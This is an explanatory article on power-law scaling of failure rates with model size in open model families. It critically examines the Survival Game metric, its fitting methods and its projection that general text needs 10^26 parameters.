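# How failure rates fall with parameter count in open model families, and what this says about reliability

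## Failure rates, model families and log-log plots

Developers build large language models in very different sizes, and the larger ones usually make fewer mistakes. To measure the difference, researchers give the same test to several sizes of one model, plot failures against parameter count on logarithmic axes, and fit a straight line. The slope shows how quickly failures fall as size increases. Some researchers extend the line to sizes that nobody has built, to estimate how large a model would have to be before people could rely on it. Zhan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) extended one such line to 10^26 parameters in *Evaluating Intelligence via Trial and Error*.

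### Parameters and tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, defines them in its *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) as "learned numerical values" that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs. Most parameters are weights, which set how strongly one quantity in the network influences another. The parameter count, N, is the usual measure of a model's size.

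Tokens are the units of text that a model reads and writes, such as whole words, parts of words and punctuation marks. The word "unbelievable" might become "un", "believe" and "able". In training, the model predicts each token of a very large body of text from the tokens before it, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token more probable. The number of parameters and the number of training tokens both affect how good the finished model is, but a plot against N shows only the number of parameters.

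The slope of a log-log plot of failure rate against model size depends on which parameters are counted. Every language model has an embedding, a table that converts each token into a list of numbers, and in small models this table takes up much of the total. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) names its models by total parameters but recommends leaving the embedding out when measuring size. Its "70M" model has only 18.9 million parameters outside the embedding, while its "12B" model has 11.3 billion. The largest model is therefore about 600 times the size of the smallest by the recommended count, compared with about 170 times by their names. For the same fall in failures, the wider range makes the slope roughly a fifth flatter.

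Mixture-of-experts models make parameter count ambiguous in another way, because they use only some of their parameters for each token, while dense models use essentially all of them. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), on Google DeepMind's current open models, lists a mixture-of-experts model with 26 billion parameters in total and 3.8 billion active. The same report gives 1.6 trillion total and 49 billion active for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open model, so the choice of count can shift that model along the horizontal axis by a factor of more than thirty. Even the smallest Gemma 4 model, nominally 2.3 billion parameters, has about 5 billion if one includes its extra embedding tables.

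### Why researchers compare within a family

A model family is a set of models of different sizes that one developer releases together, with similar design and training. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 ranges from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and EleutherAI's Pythia has eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion. Research on failures and size relies on open families like these because anyone can download the weights and run the tests, and because the sizes are public. The Gemma report's ranking of chat models gives parameter counts for the open models but not for the leading closed model.

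Size alone is a poor guide to failure rates across families. The 2.3-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model roughly matches Gemma 3 27B, the largest of the previous generation. It scores 37.5% against 20.8% on the 2026 AIME mathematics competition, but trails by 60.0% to 67.6% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) reports that the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model beats a Gemma 2 model five times its size on various mathematics and coding tasks. Better data and longer training explain much of such gaps. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) notes that Qwen's training text grew from 7 to 18 trillion tokens in one generation. A single line fitted to all these models would therefore reflect several years of progress in training as well as the effect of size.

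Comparing models within a family removes much of the influence of differences other than size. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), a study of why small models repeat an action they have just seen fail, found the effect weaker in the larger member of a family in both of its test environments. Across families, larger models did not consistently show a weaker effect, and two models of similar size could differ widely. The study therefore based its claim about size only on comparisons within families.

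Still, the members of a family can differ in more than size:

- Alibaba trained the smallest Qwen2 model on 12 trillion tokens and its larger dense siblings on about 7 trillion, according to the *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024).
- In Gemma 2 the difference runs the other way. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) gives 2, 8 and 13 trillion tokens for the 2-, 9- and 27-billion-parameter models, so the larger models had more text as well as more parameters.
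- The members of *Ministral 3* (2026), a family from the French company Mistral, are not even independent of one another. Mistral cut a 24-billion-parameter model down to 14 billion, then to 8 and to 3, and after each cut trained the smaller model to imitate the original, a technique known as distillation.

Pythia is the cleanest of the older families because all its sizes were trained on the same text in the same order, about 300 billion tokens. The number of training tokens per parameter therefore falls with size, from about 4,300 in the smallest model to 25 in the largest. *Scaling with Collapse* (2025) points out that such a decline is common in public families. Keeping the ratio constant would require more text for the larger models, so no design can hold both the text and the ratio fixed.

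### Power laws and straight lines

A power law is a relation of the form y = c·x^m, in which one quantity varies as a fixed power of another. For failures and size it reads

ε = c·N^(−β),

where ε is the failure rate, the share of single attempts at a task that are wrong, and c is a constant. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log ε = log c − β·log N.

This is the equation of a straight line in log N and log ε, with slope −β. A log-log plot has logarithmic scales on both axes, so equal distances represent equal ratios. For example, the step from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters is as wide as the step from 10 billion to 100 billion. Every power law is a straight line on such a plot, and a steeper line means a larger exponent.

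If β = 0.3, doubling the size multiplies the failure rate by 2^(−0.3), or 0.81, whatever the starting size. If a model with 1 billion parameters fails 40% of the time, one with 2 billion should fail about 32% of the time, one with 10 billion 20%, and one with 100 billion 10%. To cut failures by a factor of r, the size must grow by a factor of r^(1/β). Halving the failure rate takes about ten times the parameters. A tenfold cut, from 40% to 4% in this example, takes 10^(1/0.3), or about 2,150 times the parameters, which means a model with over 2 trillion.

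Because β is in the denominator of that exponent, small differences in slope make enormous differences in the size required. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) reports measured slopes for probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. In one task, probes had to tell true statements from false ones. The error is the chance that a probe ranks a random pair, one true statement and one false, the wrong way round, so guessing scores 0.5. These are the probe's errors, not wrong answers by the model. Over the seven sizes of Qwen2.5, the error fell from 0.18 to 0.056 along a nearly straight line on log-log axes, with an exponent of 0.22. At that slope, cutting the error tenfold would take about 35,000 times the parameters.

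Wu and Wei fitted four other families separately, and each had its own slope. Doubling the size multiplied the error by 0.76 in Qwen3.5, the steepest, and by 0.93 in Ministral 3, the flattest. If these trends continued, cutting the error tenfold would take a few hundred times the parameters in Qwen3.5 and billions of times in Ministral 3. Ministral 3's smaller models are derived from its larger ones, which may partly explain its shallow slope. Slopes also vary from test to test. *Sloth* (2024), a method for predicting benchmark scores, starts from the observation that each family and each benchmark has its own coefficients, which often leaves only three to five models for a fit.

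A failure rate cannot exceed 1, but a falling straight line extended to small enough models rises above 1 (below about 47 million parameters in the example with β = 0.3). The real curve must level off before the line reaches 1, so a single straight line can describe only part of the range of sizes.

### What goes on the vertical axis

Studies of size and failure put three different quantities on the vertical axis, and a slope for one is not a slope for another.

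The failure rate ε is the most direct. It counts wrong answers on a single try, and it falls as models grow.

The failure decay rate α comes from Zhan and colleagues. They count X, the number of wrong attempts before the first right one, and model its distribution as P(X = x) ∝ x^(−α), so long runs of failures are rarer when α is larger. If α is 1, a run of 100 failures is a tenth as likely as a run of 10; if α is 3, it is a thousandth as likely. A log-log plot of P(X = x) against x therefore has slope −α. A second log-log plot shows α against model size N. Its slope, s, is positive because α rises with size, whereas the failure rate falls. Doubling the size multiplies α by 2^s, but this does not mean that it divides the number of failures by 2^s. For instance, if α rises from 1.0 to 1.1, a run of 100 failures goes from being 10% as likely as a run of 10 to about 8% as likely.

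Loss is what training reduces. It is the average, over all tokens, of minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. For a single token, this value is 0.69 if the probability was 0.5 and 2.30 if it was 0.1. Loss can exceed 1, but it can't fall below a positive limit called the irreducible loss, because no model of any size can predict text perfectly.

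A model's loss can fall while its failure rate stays the same. Suppose a model always picks its most probable answer and gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.5. If further training raises the probability of the right answer from 0.3 to 0.4 and leaves the wrong one at 0.5, its loss on that question drops from 1.20 to 0.92, but it still picks the wrong answer. In *Scaling Laws in the Tiny Regime*, Alnemari, Qureshi and Begrazadah (2026) measured both loss and error rate on the same small image classifiers, which had between 22,000 and 20 million parameters. For the simpler of their two designs, the error rate fell with an exponent of 0.156 and the training loss with an exponent of 0.84, more than five times as steep. The largest networks had partly memorised the training images, which exaggerates the gap, and results from image classifiers may not carry over to language models. Even so,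 the mismatch is reason enough not to treat a loss exponent as a failure exponent.

### Symbols

Papers in this literature use the same Greek letters for different quantities. Zhan and colleagues use α for the decay rate of failure counts. Wu and Wei use it for the exponent that links error to size, and so do Alnemari and colleagues, who use β for a property of their image data. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024) uses α to relate loss to parameters and β to relate it to training tokens. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) uses β for how loss falls with the amount of data. Two papers can thus report "α = 0.2" for unrelated quantities. The table gives each symbol one meaning, regardless of the notation in the original papers.

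| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| N | Parameter count | Number of trained weights in a model |
| ε | Failure rate | Share of single attempts that are wrong |
| β | Error exponent | Exponent in ε ∝ N^(−β) |
| X | Failure count | Wrong attempts before the first right one |
| α | Failure decay rate | Exponent in P(X = x) ∝ x^(−α) |
| s | Decay-size slope | Slope of log α against log N |
| b | Repeated-sampling exponent | Exponent in −log(average success within k attempts) ≈ a·k^(−b), where a is a constant |

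### What "reliability" means

People usually call a model reliable if its failure rate is low enough for the job. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) takes its name from an engineering standard of 99.999% success, or one failure in 100,000 attempts. Its estimates for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, an open model specialised in mathematics, include failure probabilities from about 2 in 10,000 to 4 in 1,000, depending on the type of problem and the test setting. These are about 20 to 400 times the failure rate the standard allows. For some other combinations of model and problem type, the tests found no failures, which puts the failure probability below about 5 in a million.

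Zhan and colleagues use the word differently. They say a system finds solutions "reliably" when long runs of failure are so rare that the failure count has a finite mean and variance, which requires α above 3 under their power law. A low failure rate does not guarantee this. A model that answers 99% of questions correctly on the first try but can never answer the remaining 1% has a low failure rate and an infinite average failure count. A model with an independent 30% chance of failing on each attempt at any question has a much higher failure rate, but it fails five times in a row on only about one question in 400. The first model suits a user who needs one quick answer and can tolerate an occasional error, while the second suits a user who can easily check answers and ask again.

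In a task with many steps, the model must also get through all of them. If each step fails independently with probability ε, and any failure ruins the task, the chance of finishing n steps is (1 − ε)^n. A failure rate of 1% per step gives a 37% chance of completing 100 steps, and a failure rate of 0.1% gives 90%. Actual completion rates are often higher than this formula predicts, since a model may notice and repair a mistake, and sometimes lower, since one error can make the next more likely.

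## Counting failures before the right answer: how the decay rate is measured

The failure decay rate comes from a test that Zhan and colleagues call the Survival Game, which they explain by analogy with natural selection. Members of a species queue to answer the same question one at a time. Anyone who answers wrongly dies, and the species survives if one member answers correctly. The failure count X is the number of deaths before the first correct answer. The full test covers many questions, sets no limit on the length of the queue, and measures how X varies. Questions that a system answers correctly on the first try add no failures, so the result depends on the questions it finds hard.

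### Ranking in place of guessing

In the experiments, each model gives a score to every candidate answer, and the researchers sort the candidates from highest score to lowest. They treat this list as the order in which the model would try the answers if it guessed repeatedly, so X is the rank of the reference answer minus one. For an image classifier the candidates are the possible labels, and for a language model they are the tokens in its vocabulary. If the text so far is "The capital of Australia is" and a model scores only "Sydney" and "Melbourne" above "Canberra", then X = 2.

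Longer answers need one ranking per word. The model receives the question and the first n words of a human-written answer, then ranks the candidates for word n + 1. The tests of "writing" do the same with ordinary text, using a long passage (for example, 1,000 words or more) as context. When the answer has a fixed format, such as a number or a multiple-choice letter, the model first sees a few solved examples and then ranks candidates for the answer.

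Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, used a similar game in 1951 to study how predictable English is. In the version *Express Your Doubts* (2025) describes, a person saw a piece of text and guessed the next letter until they got it right, and Shannon recorded the number of attempts. That number depends on the text as well as the guesser, which matters when Zhan and colleagues use such counts to grade the guesser.

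### Why the thresholds are 2 and 3

Suppose X follows a power law, P(X = x) = C·x^(−α), for x = 1, 2, 3 and so on without end. The mean is the sum of each value times its probability:

E(X) = C·(1^(1−α) + 2^(1−α) + 3^(1−α) + …).

At α = 2 the bracket is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit. It has a finite total only if α is above 2. The variance also requires the sum of x²·P(X = x), whose terms are x^(2−α), and this sum has a finite total only if α is above 3. *Complex systems approach to natural language* (2024) gives the same two thresholds for power laws in general. They define the three levels of the Survival Game:

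- Limited: α is 2 or less, and both the mean and the variance are infinite.
- Capable: α is above 2 but no more than 3, so the mean is finite and the variance infinite.
- Autonomous: α is above 3, and both are finite.

In the paper's interpretation, an Autonomous system can find solutions without supervision after a manageable number of failures, and could then learn from them. A Capable system can succeed in principle, but the number of failures before it does varies wildly. A Limited system is comparable to one that blindly tries every possibility.

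The first test was recognizing handwritten digits. A linear classifier was rated Limited, a simple neural network Capable, and a convolutional network, a design suited to images, close to Autonomous. Almost everything else tested was Limited. The best image-search models had an α of about 1.7 or below, and recommendation systems scored below 1. For language models, α was closest to 2 in coding.

### Infinite averages over a finite vocabulary

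No real list of candidates is endless, so the levels depend on what Zhan and colleagues call the Infinity Assumption. Under this assumption, a failure count is effectively infinite if it approaches the number of attempts needed to try every possibility, and finite if it is much smaller. They give the example of a monkey at a keyboard, which would eventually type Shakespeare but only after an absurd number of attempts. They compare the assumption to taking the Sun as infinitely far away so that its rays can be treated as parallel.

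The assumption is easy to check for language models because their vocabulary size is known. Llama 3.1 has about 128,000 tokens, so blind guessing would fail about 64,000 times on average before finding the right one. The table shows what a power law running from 1 to 128,000 implies for tokens that a model gets wrong on its first guess.

| α | Mean failures | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10,400 | 23,600 |
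| 1.5 | 274 | 3,400 |
| 2.0 | 7.5 | 280 |
| 2.5 | 1.9 | 23 |
| 3.0 | 1.4 | 2.9 |

A model with α = 1.5 is well inside the Limited level, yet it makes less than half a percent as many failures as a blind search. By the Infinity Assumption's own wording, that count is finite. At α = 2, where the mean supposedly becomes infinite, it is 7.5, and a vocabulary ten times larger would add only 1.4. Replacing 7.5 with infinity is not a negligible error, unlike treating rays of sunlight as parallel. The scheme's warning about variability does hold up, since at α = 2 the standard deviation is nearly forty times the mean and a few very bad cases account for much of the total number of failures.

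The problem is worse with short lists. There are only ten digits, so a classifier can fail at most nine times before recognising one, and the linear classifier's average cannot be infinite. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with ten options per question, the fitted α was below 1. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) points out that the probabilities in such a power law cannot add up to 1 unless the range has an upper cutoff. A fit with α below 1 therefore makes sense only if the number of candidates is finite, which contradicts the assumption behind the levels.

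### From ranks to a fitted α

To estimate α, Zhan and colleagues count how often each value of X occurs, plot the frequencies on log-log axes and fit a straight line. Suppose that over a long text the actual next token has rank 11 in 400 cases, rank 21 in 141, rank 51 in 36 and rank 101 in 13. The values of X are then 10, 20, 50 and 100. As X grows tenfold, from 10 to 100, its frequency falls by a factor of about 31, or 10^1.49. The least-squares line through the four points has a slope of −1.49, so α is about 1.5 and the model is Limited.

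The real fits use only failure counts from 10 to 100. Above 100 the points scatter, and below 10 they form a curve that gets steeper as X increases. Between 10 and 100, R² (the share of the variation that the line accounts for) is very close to 1.

However, as the authors note, whether a mean or a variance is infinite depends entirely on the far tail. The fit leaves out the far tail, which may well not continue the line. *A Model-Driven Lossless Compression Algorithm Resistant to Mismatch* (Hu and Tang, 2026) plots the probabilities that Llama 3.1 assigns to possible next tokens against their rank. After the top five or so, the probabilities roughly followed a power law down to about rank 100,000, then dropped very quickly towards zero. If the distribution of failure counts drops in the same way, its mean and variance are finite whatever the slope between 10 and 100.

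The bend below 10 can also distort the measured slope. Word frequencies in English show a similar bend, and *Glimpse* (2024) gives the usual formula for it, in which the frequency of the word at rank k is proportional to 1/(k + 2.7)^α. The added 2.7 flattens the curve at low ranks and has less effect as k grows, but it still reduces the slope between 10 and 100 by about 9%. If failure counts had the same offset, a tail with α = 3 would be measured as about 2.7, and an Autonomous system would be classified as Capable. The true offset for failure counts may be larger or smaller.

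Fitting a line to a log-log histogram is also a poor way to estimate an exponent. Clauset and colleagues tested several methods on 10,000 whole numbers drawn from an exact power law with α = 2.5. The line through the histogram gave 1.5, an error large enough to turn a Capable system into a Limited one, and its margin of error did not reveal the problem. The error comes from rare large values. Most of them never appear in the sample, and a frequency of zero has no logarithm, so among these values the line is fitted only to the few that do appear, which sit too high on the plot. *Problems with Fitting to the Power-Law Distribution* also finds that the common line-fitting methods give biased exponents.

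Both papers prefer maximum likelihood, which picks the α that makes the observed counts most probable. For n whole-number counts x₁, x₂, … that are all at least x_min, a good approximation is

α ≈ 1 + n / [sum of ln(xᵢ / (x_min − ½))].

Take the ten failure counts 10, 11, 12, 14, 17, 20, 26, 38, 60 and 150, with x_min = 10. The logarithms add up to 9.14, so α ≈ 1 + 10/9.14 = 2.09. The standard error is roughly (α − 1)/√n, or 0.35 here, which leaves plenty of room for a true value on either side of 2. Getting the standard error down to 0.01 would take about 12,000 counts. (The formula assumes no upper limit, so a fit to the window from 10 to 100 would need a modified version.)

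The bias is probably much smaller in the Survival Game than in that demonstration, because the window cuts off the sparse end of the histogram and a large body of text contains many examples of every count. With α = 1.5 and a million tokens that the model missed on the first try, a pure power law would put nearly 400 of them at exactly X = 100. Small benchmarks are more vulnerable to the bias, and so are very good models, because at α = 3 only about one miss in 200 would have X between 10 and 100.

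The near-perfect R² is weak support for a power law. Clauset and colleagues show that samples from quite different distributions can look straight on log-log axes. A log-normal distribution (one in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve) can imitate a power law over many orders of magnitude, whereas the data here cover only one. A log-normal distribution always has a finite mean and variance, so the same points could put a system at either the Limited or the Autonomous level, depending on which curve one assumes beyond 100. R² provides neither of the tests Clauset and colleagues recommend, which are to check how far the data stray from the fitted power law, compared with artificial data that really follow it, and then to compare the fit with the alternatives.

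### One reference answer among many right ones

Checking every attempt at a mathematical proof would be very expensive, so Zhan and colleagues count failures until the model reaches one particular answer, usually one that a person wrote. They justify this with what they call the Scale-Invariance Assumption, which has two parts. The number of failures before any right answer, X, follows a power law, and the number before the reference answer is proportional to it, say kX. The proof that both have the same exponent takes one line:

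P(kX = x) = P(X = x/k) = C·(x/k)^(−α) = C·k^α·x^(−α).

The factor k^α is a constant, so multiplying every failure count by k shifts the line on the log-log plot without changing its slope.

The algebra is correct, but the authors state that they have not verified the second part of the assumption, and strict proportionality fails in a common case. If a model's first answer is right but differs from the reference, X is 0 while the count to the reference is not, so the two cannot be proportional. The relation could also be curved. If the count to the reference grew with the square of X, a true α of 3, the top of the Capable level, would appear as 2, the top of the Limited level.

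Even without the assumption, the measured counts are an upper bound, because reaching the reference can never take fewer failures than reaching the first right answer, as the paper also notes. A high measured α would therefore be good evidence of ability, but a low one may only mean that the model had other good answers.

Ordinary prose often allows several reasonable next words. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026), which compares Pythia models with people who fill in missing words, uses the fragment "He hated bees and feared encountering a". A writer could continue with "hive", "swarm" or "wasp". The Survival Game accepts only the word in the original text and counts every word ranked above it as a failure.

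The variety of human writing sets a ceiling on α. An ideal predictor would rank words by their true probability in each context, so its chance of failing exactly x times would be the true probability of the word at rank x + 1. Nobody has measured this ceiling directly, but Llama's probabilities offer a rough estimate. Across more than 100,000 contexts from Wikipedia, Hu and Tang found slopes clustering around 1.8 over the most probable tenth of the vocabulary. If those probabilities were accurate, even a perfect model could not score much above 1.8 on such text, and adding parameters could not raise α to 3.

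The true ceiling could be higher, since an uncertain model may spread its probability over more words than people use. *Predict the Next Word* (Ilia, 2024) compared GPT-2, BLOOM and ChatGPT with the range of next words that English speakers gave and found a fairly poor match, so language models are not a dependable guide to human variety. Still, there is no evidence that α can reach 3 on general text, the task on which the projection of 10^26 parameters is based.

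People are bad at predicting the next token. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022), Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues had 60 participants guess the next token in web text. The participants were right 29% of the time, against 56% for GPT-3, and a model with 125 million parameters beat every participant. The gap shrank considerably when the researchers kept only tokens that were whole words. This may be because text divides into tokens awkwardly, but the filtering may also have introduced a bias. The test measured first guesses, not α, but the result makes it hard to treat next-word ranks as a measure of how well anyone writes. Zhan and colleagues accept that people might fall short of the Autonomous level on some tasks. They defend using the human word as the reference because models learn from human text, which justifies it as a test of imitation.

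### School arithmetic and competition mathematics

Oddly, the language models in the study did worse on school arithmetic than on competition problems. They were far from the Capable level on CMath and GSM8K, collections of elementary-school problems in Chinese and English, but close to it on MATH, which comes from mathematics competitions. Zhan and colleagues conclude that current models "can hardly perform basic addition and subtraction" and see a deep difference between human and artificial intelligence.

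The two kinds of test differed, however, in what the model had to predict and what text it was given first. In the school problems, the reference answer was a number, usually of one or two digits, and the model had to rank candidates for it straight after the question. If Tom buys 3 boxes of 12 pencils and gives away 9, for example, the model has to rank "27" first without writing down that 3 × 12 is 36. In the competition problems, the reference was a full written solution, and the model ranked candidates for each next word after being given all the preceding human working. The next number is far easier to predict after "3 × 12 = 36, and 36 − 9 =". Much of a written solution is also connecting prose and repeated symbols, which even a model that could not have solved the problem can predict easily.

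This difference could produce the whole result. A model that must answer without written working may assign similar probabilities to many small numbers. With about a hundred to choose from, the failure counts would spread fairly evenly across the window used for the fit, which gives a small α. In ordinary accuracy tests, where models write out their own working, the school problems are easier than the MATH problems. The comparison therefore shows how much written working helps. Showing a real weakness in arithmetic would require the same format for both sets, either by asking for the final answers to the MATH problems directly or by ranking the words of worked solutions to the school problems.

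### The sandpile explanation

Zhan and colleagues also offer a theory of why failure counts follow a power law, based on the sandpile model in physics. In that model, grains drop onto a grid, and any site that holds too many topples onto its neighbours. Most grains cause little movement, but a few set off avalanches across the whole grid, and avalanche sizes roughly follow a power law. In the analogy, the sites are concepts, an extra grain is a small change to a question, and the avalanche is the resulting change in the correct answer. A system that has only memorised answers must search outwards from the nearest one it knows, so its failure count reflects the size of the avalanche, whereas a system that understood the task would go straight to the new answer. They simulated sandpiles in two, three and four dimensions and found steeper power laws in higher dimensions, which they liken to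 the effect of making a model larger.

The evidence for this is that the curves look alike, and there is a simpler explanation for language. *A path to natural language through tokenisation and transformers* (2026) sets out Zipf's law, under which a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank. A program that ignored the context and always listed words from most to least common would therefore produce failure counts with an α of about 1. Using the context moves the right word up the list, which makes the slope steeper, and larger models use the context better. Power laws also need no deep cause. *Random Text, Zipf's Law, Critical Length, and Implications for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that Zipf-like patterns appear even in random text. In *Language Model Evaluation Beyond Perplexity* (2021), the sample that followed Zipf's law most closely was among the worst text in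 the study, and it came from a primitive model that predicts each word from the two before it.

A direct test of the theory would change one detail in each of many questions, measure how far the correct answer moves, and check whether failures increase with that distance. The sandpile simulations cannot provide this test because they contain no questions or answers. A power law also does not show that a model lacks understanding, because a perfect predictor of human writing could produce one too.

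## Decay rates across model sizes and the projection to 10^26 parameters

Zhan and colleagues estimated α, which measures how quickly long runs of failures become rarer, for Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They plotted α against parameter count on logarithmic axes for several kinds of task. In general, α rose with size and the points lay roughly on a straight line. They then extended the lines to α = 3, where their Autonomous level begins, and got 10^26 parameters for general text.

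### Decay rate against size

The points came closest to a straight line for coding and for two factual question sets, Natural Questions and TriviaQA. On other tasks, the models with 32 and 72 billion parameters had a lower α than the trend among the smaller models would suggest.

The plots also include older models and models from other developers, such as GPT-2, OPT, GPT-Neo, Llama 1 to 3, Mistral, GLM4 and DeepSeek-V2. Larger models tended to have a higher α, but so did newer ones, so something besides size raises α. This matters for a forecast that covers decades of new models.

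On question answering, Zhan and colleagues found a large improvement between 0.5 and 16 billion parameters and slower progress after that. This is compatible with a straight line, because the first step contains five doublings and the step from 16 to 72 billion only about two, so α should rise less in the second. Size was also not the only difference, since the 16-billion-parameter model was DeepSeek-V2, a mixture-of-experts model from another developer.

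Code had a higher α than prose, partly because token frequency falls faster with rank in code. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) measures the exponent of this decline as close to 1 for Wikipedia articles and short stories, but 1.5 for solutions to programming contests. A program that only listed tokens by frequency would therefore start half a point closer to the threshold on code than on prose.

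The same paper offers a possible reason why prose improves slowly. In its simplified model of learning, the tokens that appear exactly once in a training text of m tokens make up a share of all text that shrinks as m^(1/z − 1), where z is the frequency exponent. Ten times as much training text cuts that share by more than half when z is 1.5, but only by about a tenth when z is 1.05. Because this result concerns the amount of text rather than the number of parameters, it can only partly explain the slow progress.

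### The projected sizes

The extended lines reach α = 3 at very different model sizes. The table lists these projected sizes and the waiting times that Zhan and colleagues derive from Moore's law, the observation that chip performance doubles about every 18 months.

| Task | Parameters needed | Years in the paper | Years recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, law and coding | 10^18 | 30 | 30 |
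| Knowledge questions, patents, medical and academic papers | 10^21 | 40 | 45 |
| General text | 10^26 | 70 | 70 |

The "general" task is predicting the next word of English web pages from a collection called C4. It is a single test of prediction, not an average over many kinds of work, though Zhan and colleagues describe it as requiring a grasp of all the information on the internet.

The paper calculates waiting times by taking 1 trillion parameters (10^12) as the largest model that developers can currently train and assuming that this limit doubles whenever chip performance does. Going from 10^12 to 10^18 is a millionfold increase, which requires about 20 doublings and takes 30 years. Reaching 10^21 takes 30 doublings and 45 years, and reaching 10^26 takes 46.5 doublings and 70 years. The paper gives 40 years for the middle case, 10^21, but that is only long enough to reach about 10^20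 parameters.

It is optimistic to assume that model size can double with every doubling of chip performance, because larger models usually need more training text as well. Training computation is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens, so if both double, the computation quadruples and the projected 70 years becomes 140. There may also not be enough text, since even one token per parameter would require more than five trillion times the 18 trillion tokens used to train Qwen2.5. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that larger models will need more data and better training methods. However, a calculation from Moore's law alone omits the option of buying more chips instead of waiting for better ones, which could shorten the time.

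The paper also estimates the cost of the chips needed just to load such a model. An H100 AI chip has 80 gigabytes of memory and costs about $30,000. At four bytes per parameter, a model with 10^26 parameters would need 5 × 10^15 H100s, which would cost 40 million times Apple's market value in February 2025. Many models use two bytes per parameter or fewer, but even half that cost would be unaffordable.

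The paper's comparison with human brains is less sound, because a parameter is more like a synapse, a connection between neurons, than like a neuron. Zhan and colleagues compare 10^26 parameters with the roughly 10^21 neurons in all human brains and conclude that the model would be 100,000 times larger. With roughly 10^14 synapses per brain and 10^10 people, humanity has about 10^24 synapses, which reduces the ratio to about 100.

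### How the slope determines the answer

Suppose α follows a straight line on log-log axes with slope s. If a model with N₁ parameters has a decay rate of α₁, a model with N parameters has

α = α₁·(N/N₁)^s.

Setting α to 3 and solving for the size gives

N* = N₁·(3/α₁)^(1/s).

Small changes in the slope s greatly change the size required, as with the error exponent β. The table shows this using illustrative values, not measurements. It assumes that α is 1.5 at 72 billion parameters, so α must double to reach 3, and N* is 72 billion times 2^(1/s).

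| Slope s | α at 0.5 billion | α at 72 billion | Parameters needed for α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.17 | 1.5 | 8 × 10^16 |
| 0.04 | 1.23 | 1.5 | 2 × 10^18 |
| 0.03 | 1.29 | 1.5 | 8 × 10^20 |
| 0.02 | 1.36 | 1.5 | 8 × 10^25 |

Between the first row and the last, α for the smallest model changes by less than 0.2, and the projected size changes by a factor of a billion.

In this example, a projection of 10^26 parameters corresponds to a slope of about 0.02. At that slope, each doubling of size would raise α by only 1.4%, and going from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters would raise it by about a tenth. The data span a little over two powers of ten, and the projection extends another fifteen beyond them, seven times the range of the data.

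An error of 0.005 in a slope of 0.02 would move the projected parameter count to 8 × 10^22 or 8 × 10^30. If the line were drawn through only the smallest and largest models, an error of less than 0.04 in either value of α would change the slope by that much. Fitting all seven sizes makes the slope steadier but does not remove errors that affect large and small models differently.

An error that affects every model equally can still change the projection. If the curve in the failure counts below 10 has the same shape as the one in English word frequencies, every measured α could be about 9% too low. Correcting for this would leave s unchanged but raise α₁ from 1.5 to about 1.65. With s at 0.02, the projected size would then fall roughly a hundredfold, to 7 × 10^23 parameters.

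### The bend at 32 and 72 billion parameters

Zhan and colleagues write that if the downward bend continues, a straight line would "seriously overestimate" the decay rates of larger models. They keep the line anyway, based on what they call an optimistic view. In this view, existing data and training methods are good enough for small models but hold back the largest ones, and future breakthroughs could return those models to the line.

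Some evidence supports this. If every Qwen2.5 model saw all 18 trillion tokens, the smallest had 36,000 tokens per parameter and the largest had 250. But 250 is ten times the ratio for the largest Pythia model, so the 72-billion-parameter model was not short of training text by the standards of other families. A general shortage of data or technique should also affect most tasks, yet the points for coding and factual questions stayed close to the line.

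The bend could also occur because α is nearing a ceiling set by the variety of human writing. That ceiling may be near 1.8 for Wikipedia text, if the slopes Hu and Tang found are a fair guide. Training the 72-billion-parameter model on much more text could separate the explanations, because α should return to the line if lack of data caused the bend.

If the bend lasts, extrapolating the straight line greatly underestimates the required size. For example, if α is 1.5 at 72 billion parameters and the slope falls from 0.02 to 0.01 above that size, the required size rises from about 10^26 to about 10^41 parameters.

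The optimistic view relies on better training methods to keep the line straight, but it doesn't account for those methods raising the whole line. They probably would, since newer models in the study tended to do better than older ones. If better training raised α at 72 billion parameters from 1.5 to 1.8 and left the slope at 0.02, the projected size would drop from about 10^26 parameters to about 10^22. The forecast could be much too low or much too high, depending on how training changes.

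Training has changed substantially since Qwen2.5. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, and with heavier use of reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success on practice tasks. From September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, Epoch AI measured a rise of 14 points a year in the best score, against 6 for models without this kind of reasoning. The timing does not prove that these changes caused the faster progress, and the index does not measure α. But a projection based on size alone leaves out gains of this kind, and the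 Survival Game cannot measure the benefit of working through a problem when it ranks candidate answers immediately after the question.

### Mathematics and coding by late 2026

For mathematics and coding, the projection puts the Autonomous level at 10^18 parameters, about 30 years away. Within two years of the study, AI systems were producing mathematics far beyond the school and competition problems it used.

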